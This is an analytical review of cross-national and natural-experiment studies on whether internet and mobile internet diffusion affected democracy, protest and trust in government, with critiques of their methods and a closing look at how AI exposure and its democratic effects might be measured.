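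Groshek also noticed that democracies had adopted the internet faster, with penetration rising by 17 percentage points, compared with 5 in other countries. Only six non-democracies had above-average penetration in 2003, and of those only Bahrain had become more democratic, moving from −9 to −7. Belarus fell from +7 to −7 while 14 percent of its people came online. He concluded that the internet might help democracy where it already existed but had done little for it elsewhere.

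### Forecasting each country from its own past

A year later Groshek tried a design that does not compare countries with each other at all. In *A Time–Series, Multinational Analysis of Democratic Forecasts and Internet Diffusion* (2010), he asked what each country's democracy score would have been if its earlier history had simply continued. For each of 72 countries he took at least 40 years of Polity scores up to 1993 and fitted an equation of roughly this form:

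score(t) = constant + r × score(t−1) + error(t)

For some countries he used changes in the score instead of levels. He then forecast 1994 from 1993, 1995 from the forecast for 1994, and so on to 2003, with a 95 percent interval around each forecast. If the internet had made a country much more democratic, its actual score should have risen above the interval.

Only Croatia, Indonesia and Mexico rose above their forecast democracy scores and stayed there. Haiti was above its forecast from 1994 to 1998 and then dropped back, and Belarus fell below its forecast. Mexico had only 0.04 internet users per 100 people when its score first exceeded the forecast in 1994. Indonesia had 0.44 when its score did so in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis and the resignation of the dictator Suharto. Croatia had nearly 7 users per 100 people in 2000, and an online network there had taken part in the anti-war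 movement. Groshek considers the internet a contributing factor in Croatia but not the main one.

Three countries out of 72 is also close to what chance would produce. Each country has a 2.5 percent probability of landing above its 95 percent forecast interval, so in any single year about two of the 72 should do so even if the internet had no effect.

However, the test could have detected only a very large effect. Groshek publishes the scores as logarithms, and his figures match the logarithm of the Polity score plus 12. Belarus's fall from +7 to −7, for example, appears as a fall from 2.94 to 1.61. On the original Polity scale, Croatia's forecast interval for 2003 runs from about −7 to +5, more than half the scale. Haiti's runs from the bottom of the scale to about +8. The upper limit for Belarus was already near +14 in 1994, although Polity stops at +10, so Belarus could not have scored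 above its forecast interval, whatever effect the internet had. In all three countries, the test would have missed a gain of two or three points spread over a decade.

In *A Time-Series, Multinational Analysis of Democratic Forecasts and Emerging Media Diffusion, 1994–2014*, Mays and Groshek (2017) repeated the exercise for 2004 to 2014, a period that included social media, mobile phones and the Arab Spring. This time Bhutan, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Nepal remained more democratic than forecast. Bhutan's king had himself chosen democracy, and only about 6 percent of the population was online when the country held its first national elections in 2007. Nepal's and Myanmar's transitions also came when few people had internet access.

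Kyrgyzstan is the best case for an effect of the internet on democracy. Protesters drove out the president in 2005, when about 10 percent of Kyrgyz were online, and opposition blogs had helped spread information. In neighbouring Tajikistan, where about 0.3 percent were online, an election the same year changed nothing. But two countries can differ in many other ways, and Mays and Groshek do not think the internet was the main cause in Kyrgyzstan.

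Fourteen countries fell below their forecasts at some point. Their average internet penetration in 2014 was 45 percent, compared with 20 percent in the four countries that beat their forecasts. Mays and Groshek describe the fourteen as countries that "de-democratized", but several of them did not. Mexico's score had not changed, and it fell below the forecast only because the forecast extended Mexico's earlier gains. Spain and Portugal are also among the fourteen, although both held Polity's top score of 10 throughout those years. Rich, well-connected democracies that could not score any higher therefore raised the group's average penetration, and the contrast between 45 and 20 percent is not evidence that the internet harms democracy.

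Together, the two studies are good evidence against the boldest claim made about the internet in the 1990s, that it would soon set off democratic transitions in most of the countries it reached. They have little bearing on whether it had a gradual effect on democracy.

### Which governments admit the internet

Milner (2006), in *The Digital Divide*, points out that governments largely control internet access, which the early studies treated as outside government control. Governments license providers, influence the price of a connection and decide what users may read. She argues that autocrats have more reason than democratic leaders to obstruct the internet, because it gives citizens uncensored information and helps them organise. Autocrats can also obstruct it more easily, since they do not face voters who would remove them for it. Even an autocrat who wants the internet for economic growth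 has trouble convincing investors that the government will not interfere later.

Governments had many ways to slow the spread of the internet. Jordan used high taxes and a state monopoly to keep prices up, and around 2000 it had fewer than 30,000 people online. Cuba gave access to only a few institutions. China required providers to monitor their users, and researchers who tested about 200,000 websites found nearly 19,000 blocked there. Blocking can also slow adoption, because people have less reason to pay for a connection if they cannot reach the sites they want. Each person who stays offline also makes the network less useful to everyone else.

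In 2000, 12 percent of people in the average democracy were online and 2 percent in the average autocracy. Part of that gap is due to wealth, but a gap remains among countries of similar income. Among middle-income countries the shares were 6 and 2 percent, and among rich ones about 30 and 17 percent.

Milner then used a panel of up to 170 countries from 1991 to 2001, with country fixed effects, to predict each country's internet use from its democracy score the year before. One extra point on the Polity scale was associated with about 3 percent more users. A country that moved ten points towards democracy would therefore have nearly 40 percent more users than if its score had not changed. The association was also positive with two other measures of democracy, and the result held when she controlled for income, urbanisation and telephone lines.

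Milner's evidence is better than the early correlations because Milner compares each country with itself over time and measures democracy first. It doesn't prove that democracy was the cause, since a government that holds free elections for the first time may open up its economy in the same years. Crenshaw and Robison studied internet use between 1995 and 2007 and concluded that authoritarian countries can also expand it for the sake of trade, according to Ohio State University's *Democracy not vital for Internet to flourish in some countries*.

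Even so, Milner's result means that reverse causation could explain much of the correlation in Best and Wade's and Groshek's studies. Rhue and Sundararajan (2011), in *Digital Access, Political Networks and the Diffusion of Democracy*, tried to address this with a model of 152 countries from 2000 to 2008 in which digital access, democracy and trade ties could influence one another. They still found a positive relationship between digital access and civil liberties, with mobile phones mattering more than the internet. Such a model separates the two directions of influence only if its assumptions about timing are right, which is hard to check with nine years of data.

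### The internet in autocracies

Rød and Weidmann (2015), in *Empowering activists or autocrats?*, studied only autocracies, from 1993 to 2010. This removed the contrast between democracies and autocracies that had dominated earlier work. They asked which autocracies expanded the internet and whether those that did became more likely to move towards democracy.

They reasoned that rulers who censor the press heavily should be the most reluctant to allow the internet if it mainly helps the opposition, and the most eager if it mainly helps the government. They measure censorship with Freedom House's press index, which runs from 0 for none to 100 for complete control. The panel has up to 1,027 observations from 81 countries, with country fixed effects and controls for income, growth, trade, civil war, population and the age and type of the regime.

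Heavier censorship went with more internet access. Ten more points of censorship predicted 0.29 to 0.33 percentage points more penetration, and 0.35 to 0.38 points in models of the yearly change. Both estimates are additions per year, because even the first set of models controls for the previous year's penetration. If the difference in censorship lasted ten years, the gap in penetration would grow to about four points. By comparison, average penetration in autocracies had reached only 20 percent by 2010.

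The adoption models have country fixed effects but no listed year effects, so a general rise in press censorship among autocracies while the internet was spreading could produce the association. Rød and Weidmann modelled yearly changes to guard against this, but that helps only partly, because the yearly increases in penetration tended to grow as the internet spread. They also found that penetration did not predict later censorship.

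Rød and Weidmann's result and Milner's finding that less democratic governments held the internet back can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Milner compared the whole range of regimes in the first decade of the internet, while Rød and Weidmann compared autocracies over a longer period in which filtering and monitoring improved. Saudi Arabia fits both accounts. In Milner's data, less than 1 percent of Saudis were online in 2000. Rød explains in Good Authority, a political science website, that the monarchy delayed public access until it had a censorship system and a single gateway under government control. More than 60 percent of Saudis later came online. A ruler who fears the internet may keep it out at first and expand it quickly after learning to control it.

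For the second question, Rød and Weidmann measured democratic change as any increase in a country's Polity score and, more strictly, as a full transition to democracy. They found no detectable effect of internet penetration on either.

Rød and Weidmann used random effects in these models rather than country fixed effects. Random effects allow each country its own starting level but assume that these levels are unrelated to internet use and the other predictors. That assumption is doubtful because a government with high state capacity, for instance, may be better both at building networks and at surviving. The models control for income and oil but not for state capacity, so confounding could cancel a real effect of the internet in the opposite direction.

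### How much the null result allows

The main coefficient is −0.008 for each percentage point of penetration, with a standard error of 0.021. It applies to the logarithm of the odds of democratic change, where the odds are the probability that a change happens divided by the probability that it does not. To find what the result implies for a 20-point rise, roughly what the average autocracy went through between 1993 and 2010, one takes the coefficient plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, multiplies by 20 and undoes the logarithm:

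odds multiplied by = exp(20 × coefficient)

| | Coefficient per point | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | −0.049 | 0.37 |
| Best estimate | −0.008 | 0.85 |
| Upper limit | 0.033 | 1.94 |

The result is therefore compatible with anything from a cut of about 60 percent in the odds of a move towards democracy to almost a doubling. Between 2006 and 2010, such moves occurred in about 6 percent of the country-years that Rød and Weidmann list. Applied to that rate, the interval corresponds to a chance of about 2 to 11 percent a year. If those rates held for ten years, the chance of at least one move towards democracy would be about 21 percent at the lower limit and 69 percent at the upper.

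For full transitions to democracy, which are rarer, the coefficient is −0.066 with a standard error of 0.062. The effect of a 20-point rise could therefore range from nearly eliminating transitions to tripling their odds.

The standard error also determines the study's statistical power. The study has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent level only if the true coefficient is at least about 2.8 standard errors from zero. To reach that threshold, a 20-point rise would have to more than triple the odds of democratic change or cut them by about 70 percent. Most plausible effects are smaller than that.

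Rød and Weidmann are careful in places to say that they cannot conclude that the internet either promoted or deterred change. But they also treat the absence of an effect as moderate support for the view that the internet is a tool of repression, and the absence of an effect does not support that view. If the internet strengthened dictators, moves towards democracy should become less likely, and the data do not establish either a decrease or an increase.

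### The shifts of 2006 to 2010

Since social media took off only near the end of their period, Rød and Weidmann also listed every change in Polity scores from 2006 to 2010, dividing the autocracies at the median level of internet penetration:

| Internet penetration | Moves towards democracy | Moves towards autocracy | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below median | 11, in 9 countries | 0 | 136 country-years |
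| Above median | 7, in 5 countries | 8, in 6 countries | 129 country-years |

The difference in democratic moves, 11 against 7, could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference in autocratic moves, because all six countries that made them had above-median internet penetration. If the internet made no difference and each country were equally likely to fall in either half, the probability of that would be 1 in 64.

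However, the table has no controls, and the six countries include Russia, Iran and Venezuela, which have large oil revenues and are much richer than most autocracies with little internet access. They may also have had more democracy left to lose. A country near the bottom of Polity's scale can hardly move further down, while Venezuela still had competitive elections. Kyrgyzstan, which Mays and Groshek count as a lasting democratic success from 2005, appears in the table four times, because its score rose in 2006, fell in 2007 and 2009, and rose again in 2010. The table is a reason to study the later period more closely, but it is weak evidence that the internet caused these losses.

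### Internet use and protest

Regime changes are rare, so some researchers have studied protest, which is far more common and is one of the main ways the internet might threaten a ruler. The first results conflicted. Ruijgrok examined more than 130 countries between 1990 and 2013 and found that higher internet penetration was associated with more protests in autocracies but not in democracies. Weidmann and Rød compared 1,564 cities in 61 countries between 2005 and 2012 and found that, in autocracies, cities with more internet traffic had fewer protests.

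Kuznetsova and Tolbert (2023), in *Modelling temporal dynamics*, suggest that the internet's effect on protest changed over time. They counted anti-government protests of at least 50 people in 151 countries from 1990 to 2020. Up to 2010, rising internet penetration was associated with more protests in non-democracies. From 2011 to 2020, they found no effect in any type of regime. Their explanation is that the internet at first spread faster than authoritarian governments could control it, but those governments then caught up.

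The explanation is plausible, but some of Kuznetsova and Tolbert's other results do not fit it well. Mobile phone subscriptions show the opposite pattern in autocracies, with no clear effect before 2010 and a small positive one afterwards. They attribute the earlier result to the small number of phones. More internet censorship also made little difference to the association between access and protest. They suggest that governments now rely more on propaganda and distraction than on blocking, but their data cannot test this. A significant estimate in one decade followed by an insignificant one in the next does not establish that the effect changed, especially since internet use was already high in many countries by 2010.

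The size of the effect is also unclear. Kuznetsova and Tolbert report that in a country halfway up V-Dem's electoral index, a 1 percent increase in internet penetration is associated with 0.23 more protests a year. But they measure penetration in logarithms, so the 0.23 probably corresponds to an increase of one logarithmic unit, or nearly three times as many people online. If it corresponded to a 1 percent increase, doubling penetration would add about 16 protests a year, far more than the modest effect they describe.

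Kuznetsova and Tolbert take their protest counts from news reports, so the counts may rise with internet use simply because protests become easier to record. Little and Meng raised a similar concern about democracy scores. Kuznetsova and Tolbert also use random effects in their main models, although they say that fixed effects give similar results. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing districts within a country before and after mobile coverage arrived, since the districts share the same national government.

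Even a reliable effect on protest would not establish how the internet affects political regimes. Protest is one way the internet could change a regime, but rulers survive most protests. Some respond with harsher repression, so more protest could lead to less democracy.

### Which lessons apply to AI

Governments decide how much AI to adopt, just as they decided how freely to admit the internet, so Milner's problem applies to AI too. With AI, the bias may make the technology look harmful, because autocrats who feared the internet may welcome surveillance AI, and governments may buy it in response to unrest. Researchers therefore need to study who adopts AI, and why, before they interpret any correlation with democracy.

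Early internet studies by Kedzie and Groshek found strong associations with democracy when about 1 percent of people or fewer were online. These results suggest checking whether the countries that now use the most AI already differed from others in how democratic they were before the technology worked well. If they did, AI cannot have caused that difference.

Low statistical power will be at least as serious a problem. Suppose a 20-point rise in the use of a technology increases the odds of democratic change by half, which would be an important effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, Rød and Weidmann would have needed a standard error of about 0.007 instead of 0.021, which requires more than eight times as many observations. At roughly 58 autocracies a year, that is about 150 years of data. A panel on AI covers far fewer years than theirs did. Until researchers find more frequent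 outcomes or better sources of variation, studies will most likely find no significant effect of AI on regime change, whether or not AI matters.

Other conclusions depend on the internet being a medium of communication. It gave citizens foreign news and a way to find each other, and it gave governments a way to monitor them, filter what they read and send them propaganda. An average effect near zero could result from large benefits to both the opposition and the government. A police force can install face recognition without giving citizens anything in return, so the internet's uncertain record is a poor guide to surveillance AI. It is a somewhat better guide to chatbots, which people can use to get information their government doesn't want them to have, though a chatbot does not by itself connect them with others who share their views.

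Autocrats also faced a trade-off over the internet, since keeping it out meant giving up some economic growth. The trade-off is smaller for surveillance AI, because a government can buy it for the police and still restrict what the public may use.

Studies of the internet and of surveillance AI need different measures of exposure. The share of people online was a sensible measure when the supposed effect came from citizens reading and organising. A measure for surveillance AI should capture which agencies use it and on how many people. The two technologies also interact, because software that scans messages has more to scan where more people are online. Researchers who estimate the effect of AI will therefore need to include internet penetration in their models, and should allow for the possibility that the same AI system has a larger effect in a well-connected country.

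## Natural experiments with mobile internet

Governments decide how much internet access to allow, which makes it hard to interpret a correlation between internet use and democracy. In a natural experiment, researchers avoid this problem by using differences in access that have causes unrelated to politics. Lightning is one such cause for mobile networks. It damages antennas and causes power surges, so phone companies expand coverage more slowly where it strikes often.

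Economists have used lightning to study protest in Africa and confidence in governments around the world. Their results are more credible than those of the country panels, but they concern opinions and protests, so drawing conclusions about regimes requires a further argument.

### How lightning can replace an experiment

Imagine two districts in the same country that had no mobile coverage ten years ago. One has frequent thunderstorms, and its network now reaches 40 percent of residents. The other has few, and its network reaches 60 percent. Approval of the government has fallen by 5 points in the stormy district and by 7 points in the quiet one. If lightning matters only because it slows the network, the extra 20 points of coverage caused the extra 2-point fall. More generally:

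effect of coverage = effect of lightning on the outcome / effect of lightning on coverage

The ratio here is −2/20, so approval falls by 0.1 points for each additional point of coverage. Lightning is an instrument for coverage, as past savings rates were for income in the work of Acemoglu and colleagues.

An instrument must meet two conditions. The first, relevance, is that it must affect the technology's spread. Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Liberation Technology*, tested whether lightning did so across 10,409 squares of Africa, each about 55 kilometres wide. Where lightning was one standard deviation more frequent, mobile phone coverage grew by about 0.25 percentage points less each year, or 3.75 points less over 15 years. This effect is small compared with the overall rise in coverage, from 9 to 64 percent of Africa's population between 1998 and 2012. In rich countries lightning can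 fail the condition, because companies can afford surge protection.

The second condition, the exclusion restriction, is that the instrument affects the outcome only through the technology. Lightning could violate this condition because it also damages power lines, and power cuts may make people angry with their government. A World Bank blog post, *Are lightning strikes the new rainfall IV*, lists studies that use lightning as an instrument for power cuts, landlines, computers, the internet and two generations of mobile network. If lightning affects all of these, an effect that one study attributes to phones may be partly due to something else. Mellon, in *Rain, rain, go away*, makes the same objection to weather instruments in general and counts 194 potential violations of the exclusion restriction.

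Permanent differences between stormy and quiet places don't bias the estimates, because researchers compare each place with itself over time. But anything besides mobile internet that makes stormy places change differently from quiet ones can bias them. Suppose electricity also spreads more slowly in stormy places, and getting it makes people happier with their government. Approval would then rise faster in quiet places, which would hide a negative effect of mobile internet but could not create one. For protest, the direction of the bias is harder to guess.

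Even a small violation can greatly bias the estimate when the instrument is weak. In the African data, one standard deviation of lightning changes coverage by only 0.0375 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the same amount of lightning changed protest by 1 percent through some route other than coverage, the formula would convert that 1 percent into a false effect of about 27 percent for full coverage (0.01/0.0375).

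Neighbouring places also tend to share weather and political trends, so a thousand districts may provide far fewer than a thousand independent comparisons. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) reports that, in simulations of this problem, standard tests found a nonexistent effect in up to 99 percent of cases.

Researchers can't prove that the exclusion restriction holds, but they can look for signs that it fails. Manacorda and Tesei checked the years before Africa had mobile phones. If lightning affected protest other than through phones, the connection should already have existed then, but they found none until coverage began to spread. This is good evidence against causes already present in the early 1990s, though it can't rule out another technology that spread at the same time as phones.

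### Mobile internet and confidence in government

*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) studies third-generation (3G) networks, the first on which people could easily browse the web and watch videos on a phone. It combines coverage maps with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. Gallup asked yes-or-no questions about whether respondents had confidence in the national government, the courts and the honesty of elections, and whether corruption in government was widespread.

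Their main estimate does not use lightning. It comes from an equation like the one for country panels, with a constant for each region in place of each country. The coefficient for confidence in the national government is −0.063, so a region that went from no coverage to full coverage would see confidence fall by 6.3 percentage points. Coverage in the average region actually rose by 39 points:

−0.063 × 39 ≈ −2.5 percentage points

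That is a 2.5-point fall from an average of 51 percent. Among rural residents the fall was 3.5 points. The share of people who think their government is corrupt rose by 1.4 points from 77 percent. On an index that combines all four questions, ten years of 3G expansion had about the same effect as a 2.2-point rise in the unemployment rate.

The main worry is that companies may have expanded into regions where governments were losing support anyway. Guriev and colleagues therefore examined 452 regions where coverage jumped by more than 50 points within a year. Approval fell right after the jump and showed no clear trend before it. But by their own calculation, the test would reliably detect an earlier decline only if approval had been falling by about 1.9 points a year, half the estimated effect of the jump.

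Other checks are more reassuring. The older 2G networks carry calls and text messages but hardly any internet, and approval did not fall when they arrived. Nor did 3G affect people's life satisfaction or their confidence in the local police, whose work they can see for themselves. When Guriev and colleagues compared only regions of the same country in the same year, the effect shrank but remained statistically significant for five of six measures.

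Guriev and colleagues then used lightning as an instrument and estimated that full coverage lowers the approval index by 33 points out of 100 in the poorer half of countries, compared with 12 in the ordinary estimate. They suggest two reasons for the gap. Errors in the coverage maps may weaken the ordinary estimate, and lightning matters most in places where people already had little political information. The World Bank post notes that lightning can only show what happens in poor and marginal places, since companies will always find it worthwhile to protect a network in a prosperous city.

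Both explanations are reasonable, but the lightning estimate may also be too big. In the poorer countries, it implies that 3G persuaded 115 percent of the people it could have persuaded, which is possible only if connected phones also influenced people who did not own one. In Russia, for example, about 10 percent of people who had never used the internet had seen or heard of a 2017 YouTube film about the prime minister's corruption. But a modest violation of the exclusion restriction could also inflate the estimate. The lightning result supports the direction of the effect, but the ordinary estimate of 2.5 points is the better guide to its size.

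### Censorship and corruption

Guriev and colleagues found no effect of 3G on approval where governments heavily censored the internet, although 3G still brought more people online. Where governments controlled newspapers and television but left the internet free, approval fell more than elsewhere. The level of democracy made no detectable difference to the size of the fall.

Governments may censor because they are unpopular, but Guriev and colleagues calculate that this would make censorship look less effective than it is. A harder problem is that people in heavily censored countries may hide their opinions from interviewers. The share who refused to answer or said they did not know was unrelated to 3G expansion, which is somewhat reassuring, but frightened respondents may instead claim to approve of their government. Such false answers could account for some of the missing effect.

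3G seems to lower approval of governments largely by exposing real corruption. Guriev and colleagues measured corruption by how much space analysts gave it in reports for investors. In regions with full 3G coverage, the share of people who believed their government was clean fell by 2.9 percentage points when reported corruption rose by a typical amount. In regions without coverage, it fell by 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero. In the eight least corrupt countries, including Denmark, Japan and Switzerland, approval rose as 3G spread, perhaps because people learned that their government compared well with others.

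### Votes in Europe

Guriev and colleagues also looked at 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies between 2007 and 2018. Coverage in the average district rose from 37 to 90 percent of residents during the decade. The estimated effects of that rise are large:

| | Average share of the vote | Change due to 3G, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling party | 30% | −4.7 |
| Right-wing populists | 13.6% | +4.6 |
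| Left-wing populists | 6.5% | +3.6 |
| All populists | 26% | +6.1 |

The gain for all populists is about 2 points smaller than the combined gains of left-wing and right-wing populists, which implies that other populist parties lost about that much. Guriev and colleagues report no effect on those parties' share of votes cast, but a statistically significant loss as a share of registered voters. Green parties and the rest of the non-populist opposition gained nothing. Turnout fell by about 2 points, and populists gained only 2.5 points as a share of registered voters, so part of their gain in vote share came from other parties' supporters staying at home. Populists in government also lost votes.

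These estimates are less secure than the survey results. Lightning does not predict coverage in Europe, so they lack an instrument. By 2017 nearly every district had 3G, so coverage grew most in places that had lacked it in 2008, many of which were probably rural or poor. If such places were turning to populists after the financial crisis for economic reasons, the estimated effect of 3G would include some of that shift. Guriev and colleagues use the brightness of lights at night to control for district income, but they measure unemployment only for whole countries. A later study by Manacorda, Tabellini and Tesei also found that mobile internet increased support for extreme right-wing parties in Europe, according to *Liberation Technology*, a summary for general readers from Microeconomic Insights.

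### Phones and protest in Africa

Manacorda and Tesei studied almost all of Africa from 1998 to 2012, when nearly all mobile coverage was 2G. They counted protests in three databases compiled from news reports. Their equation has a separate constant for each grid square and for each country in each year, so they compare changes in protest between squares in the same country. They use lightning as an instrument for coverage.

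On average, coverage had no detectable effect on protest in this period, when African economies grew by 4.9 percent a year. But Manacorda and Tesei found that the effect depended on national growth. In the largest database, when growth fell by 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 23 percent more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none. In the two smaller, hand-compiled databases, the difference was 7.5 and 8.6 percent. The effect was stronger in autocracies and where the state controlled the media.

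West Africa's food riots fit this account. Food prices rose by about 12 percent in both Senegal and Mali in 2008, and both economies slowed. Senegal, where 74 percent of people had mobile coverage, had riots in 2007 and 2008, while Mali, with 7 percent coverage, had none. Phones seem to help people act on existing grievances by spreading news of a bad economy and letting them know that others will protest.

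Since the counts come from news reports, phones might only make protests easier to report. In that case the extra protests in covered areas should mostly be small ones that journalists would otherwise have missed, and the number of protesters should hardly change. In the one database that records crowd sizes, the number of protesters reacted even more strongly than the number of protests. Surveys agree: when growth fell by 4 points, the share of people who said they had protested rose by 3.1 points more in areas where everyone used a mobile phone than in areas where nobody did, compared with an average of 12 percent. (Lightning predicted coverage too poorly in the survey sample to serve as an instrument, so this comparison could still reflect other differences between the areas.)

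The result is weaker in some versions of the analysis. Manacorda and Tesei's main estimates give more weight to populous squares. With equal weights, the estimates are similar in size but no longer statistically significant. When Manacorda and Tesei also let the effect of growth vary with rainfall, temperature, population and the brightness of lights at night, the result remains significant in only one of the three databases. Because they compare areas within a country, they cannot tell whether phones increased the national number of protests or partly moved protests to places with a signal.

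### A review of 496 articles

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022), the broadest survey of this research, covers 496 articles. In autocracies and emerging democracies, researchers often found that digital media was associated with greater political participation and news consumption. Declining trust and growing populism and polarization were more pronounced in established democracies.

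The review concentrated on articles with causal evidence. *How dangerous is digital media for democracy*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes these as including large field experiments on social media platforms and studies with data from several points in time. Of these two, only the field experiments remove confounding, through random assignment.

The contrast between regimes may partly reflect what researchers looked for, if they study polarization mainly in rich democracies and mobilization mainly in autocracies. Guriev and colleagues asked the same questions everywhere, and their results do not fit the contrast well. The effect on approval did not vary with the level of democracy, and approval rose in some of the world's most established democracies.

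The contrast also depends partly on how the outcomes are judged. The Max Planck Institute describes declining trust in institutions as beneficial in emerging democracies and potentially destabilising in established ones. That may be right, but it is a judgement about what lower trust leads to, and the ten outcomes the reviewers focused on, such as trust, populism and misinformation, do not include regime change.

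### From attitudes to regimes

Researchers cannot simply repeat these studies with regime change as the outcome. All the regions of a country have the same national regime, so a comparison between them cancels out anything that mobile internet did to the country as a whole. To get from approval to the regime, one needs a second link:

effect on the regime = effect of coverage on approval × effect of approval on the regime + effects by other routes

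Guriev and colleagues estimate the first factor. Nobody has a comparable estimate of the second, and even its sign varies from case to case.

Falling confidence in a government can help very different challengers, and a survey that measures only confidence can't show the difference. In Romania, lower approval worked as democratic theory says it should. Victor Ponta's alliance won 59 percent of the vote in 2012, when Romania was the second most corrupt country in the European Union. Two years later Ponta, the prime minister, ran for president and lost to Klaus Iohannis, who ran against corruption and published eight Facebook posts a day in the last two weeks of the campaign. In Brazil, voters' anger at the political establishment helped Jair Bolsonaro win the presidency in 2018, after a campaign in which false stories spread widely on WhatsApp. He lost the next election, and in September 2025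 Brazil's Supreme Court convicted him of plotting a coup to stay in power.

The effect on democracy depends on which challengers win, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the loss of approval changes the winner in one election out of ten, and that a good challenger raises the country's democracy score by 0.1 while a bad one lowers it by 0.1. If 70 percent of the winning challengers are good, the average effect on democracy is +0.004. If 30 percent are good, it is −0.004. The effect on approval is the same in both cases, so measuring it more precisely would not reveal the effect on democracy. An experiment on how AI-written messages change opinions would have the same limitation.

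Protest is also hard to interpret, because its effect on a regime can change over the years. In December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after officials seized his goods, and a phone video of the crowd that gathered afterwards spread online and on television. President Ben Ali fled within a month, and Tunisia held competitive elections for the next decade. In July 2021 President Kais Saied suspended parliament and began to rule by decree. In 2015 a researcher measuring the effect of the protests would have found a large gain for democracy, but most of that gain had disappeared by 2023.

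Myanmar's protests did not bring even a temporary gain, and the generals stayed in power. After the army seized power in February 2021, people organised huge demonstrations on Facebook, and six weeks later the junta cut off mobile data nationwide. Fertig, in *Technology of liberation or control*, used the shutdown as a natural experiment by comparing townships that had relied heavily on mobile internet with those that had not. Protests fell by an additional 8 to 9 percent for every 10,000 people connected, so the internet had been helping people to protest. The army then arrested growing numbers of people for what they posted, while its supporters flooded Facebook with threats and propaganda. Later shutdowns had no significant effect on protest. Fertig attributes this to the army's control of the network, although there may also have been fewer protests left to prevent.

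## Country-level studies of AI and democracy

Few studies have compared many countries to find out how AI affects democracy. The most direct ones appeared in 2025 and are open to the same objections as country-level studies of the internet. AI adds further difficulties because researchers disagree on how to measure a country's exposure to it, and because the leading chatbots reached most countries at almost the same time.

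### Two negative findings

Chehoudi (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, studied 72 countries that published national AI strategies between 2010 and 2023. The model includes country and year effects, so it tests whether democracy declined more than average in countries where AI developed faster than average. Chehoudi finds that it did. The study also suggests that well-established parliamentary systems may limit the damage better than presidential ones.

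This result is better evidence than a simple correlation, because neither stable differences between countries nor a decline shared by all 72 can explain it. But a third factor that changed in the same countries could have produced it, and so could governments investing more in AI as they became more authoritarian.

Chu, Chang and Lin (2025) reach a similar conclusion about the past ten years in *Why does AI hinder democratization?*. They argue that rulers and civil society groups can both use AI, but that rulers usually gain more because AI is most useful when combined with large administrative datasets, which governments are more likely to have. They prove mathematically that, if so, advances in AI help rulers in autocracies and fragile democracies control civil society.

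The proof assumes that governments gain more, so the case still depends on whether they do. That is plausible when a tax authority or police force applies AI to millions of records, but less obvious for a chatbot that an opposition party can use just as easily. Chu and colleagues also group AI with information and communication technology in general. Phones and internet access spread much further than AI in those ten years, so they may account for much of the estimated effect.

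The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they cover much the same decade. Average democracy scores were falling in those years, and anything else that happened then could have biased both results.

### Better-governed countries are readier for AI

The closest thing to an opposite result comes from research on how well countries are governed rather than how democratic they are. In *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (2026), Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues find that countries whose governments are readier to use AI are also more politically stable, with a correlation of about 0.65.

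Zakharkina (2025), in *Does Government AI Readiness Improve Good Governance?*, shows how little such a correlation may mean. The study compares AI readiness, scored from 0 to 100, with the Chandler Good Government Index, which runs from 0 to 1, in 97 countries from 2021 to 2024. Zakharkina fitted three models to the same data:

| Model | Change in government score for 10 more points of readiness |
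|---|---|
| Random effects, which also use differences between countries | +0.039 |
| Country effects only | −0.009 |
| Country and year effects | −0.008 |

The positive association comes from differences between countries. A country with a competent civil service scores well on both indices, and probably did before it had any AI. When Zakharkina compares each country with itself over time, the association disappears. The estimate with both sets of effects is not statistically significant, and its 95 percent interval, roughly −0.021 to +0.004, excludes the +0.039.

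Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues also tested whether a rise in AI readiness within a country predicted better digital government between 2019 and 2023. They found almost no relationship, though four years may be too short for better preparation to improve a government's work. They then compared up to three years before and after each country's first national AI strategy, and the changes were again small and uncertain.

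### What counts as AI

"AI development" can mean many things, and the choice of measure can decide the result.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Does it include government quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents and publications | Where people invent AI | AI bought from abroad | No |
| Private investment | Where AI companies raise money | Government spending, and use | No |
| National strategies | When a government announced its plans | Whether it carried them out | Indirectly |
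| Readiness indices | Skills, infrastructure and institutions | Actual use | Yes |
| Company usage data | How many people use certain products | Use by police and security agencies | No |

Patents and investment are good measures for studying economic competition but poor ones for studying democracy. A government that imports all its face recognition software may have no AI patents, and an American company's patents may cover products that people use mainly in other countries.

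Readiness indices cover the most countries, and political scientists and economists use them often. The best known is Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index*. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues report that in the 2023 edition the United States scored 84.8, Singapore 82.0, the Netherlands 74.5 and China about 70. China loses points for its lack of open government, despite its strong research. This is a serious flaw for a study of AI and democracy, since China looks less exposed to AI than the Netherlands partly because it is less democratic.

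The overlap continues in the latest edition, where readiness now includes oversight, redress and public engagement, according to CADE's *Oxford's Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released*. If a ruler weakens independent oversight, the country's readiness and democracy scores may both fall, which would produce a positive association even if AI had no effect. Oxford Insights also changed the central question behind the eighth edition of the *Government AI Readiness Index* (2026), so a country's score may differ from the previous year's even if nothing in the country changed.

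Researchers disagree about what the Oxford index measures. Zakharkina uses it as the measure of AI. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), a study of ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, instead measures AI by the concentration of people with AI skills and includes the index as an alternative benchmark for governance.

Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues defend readiness scores because different indices agree. The Oxford index correlates with four other measures (0.74 to 0.89), which they interpret as evidence of a common underlying "AI capacity". But two of the four, the United Nations' index of digital government and the number of broadband subscriptions, do not measure AI. The Oxford index correlates slightly more closely with the digital government index (0.89) than with the International Monetary Fund's index of preparedness for AI (0.86). The common factor could just as well be general development.

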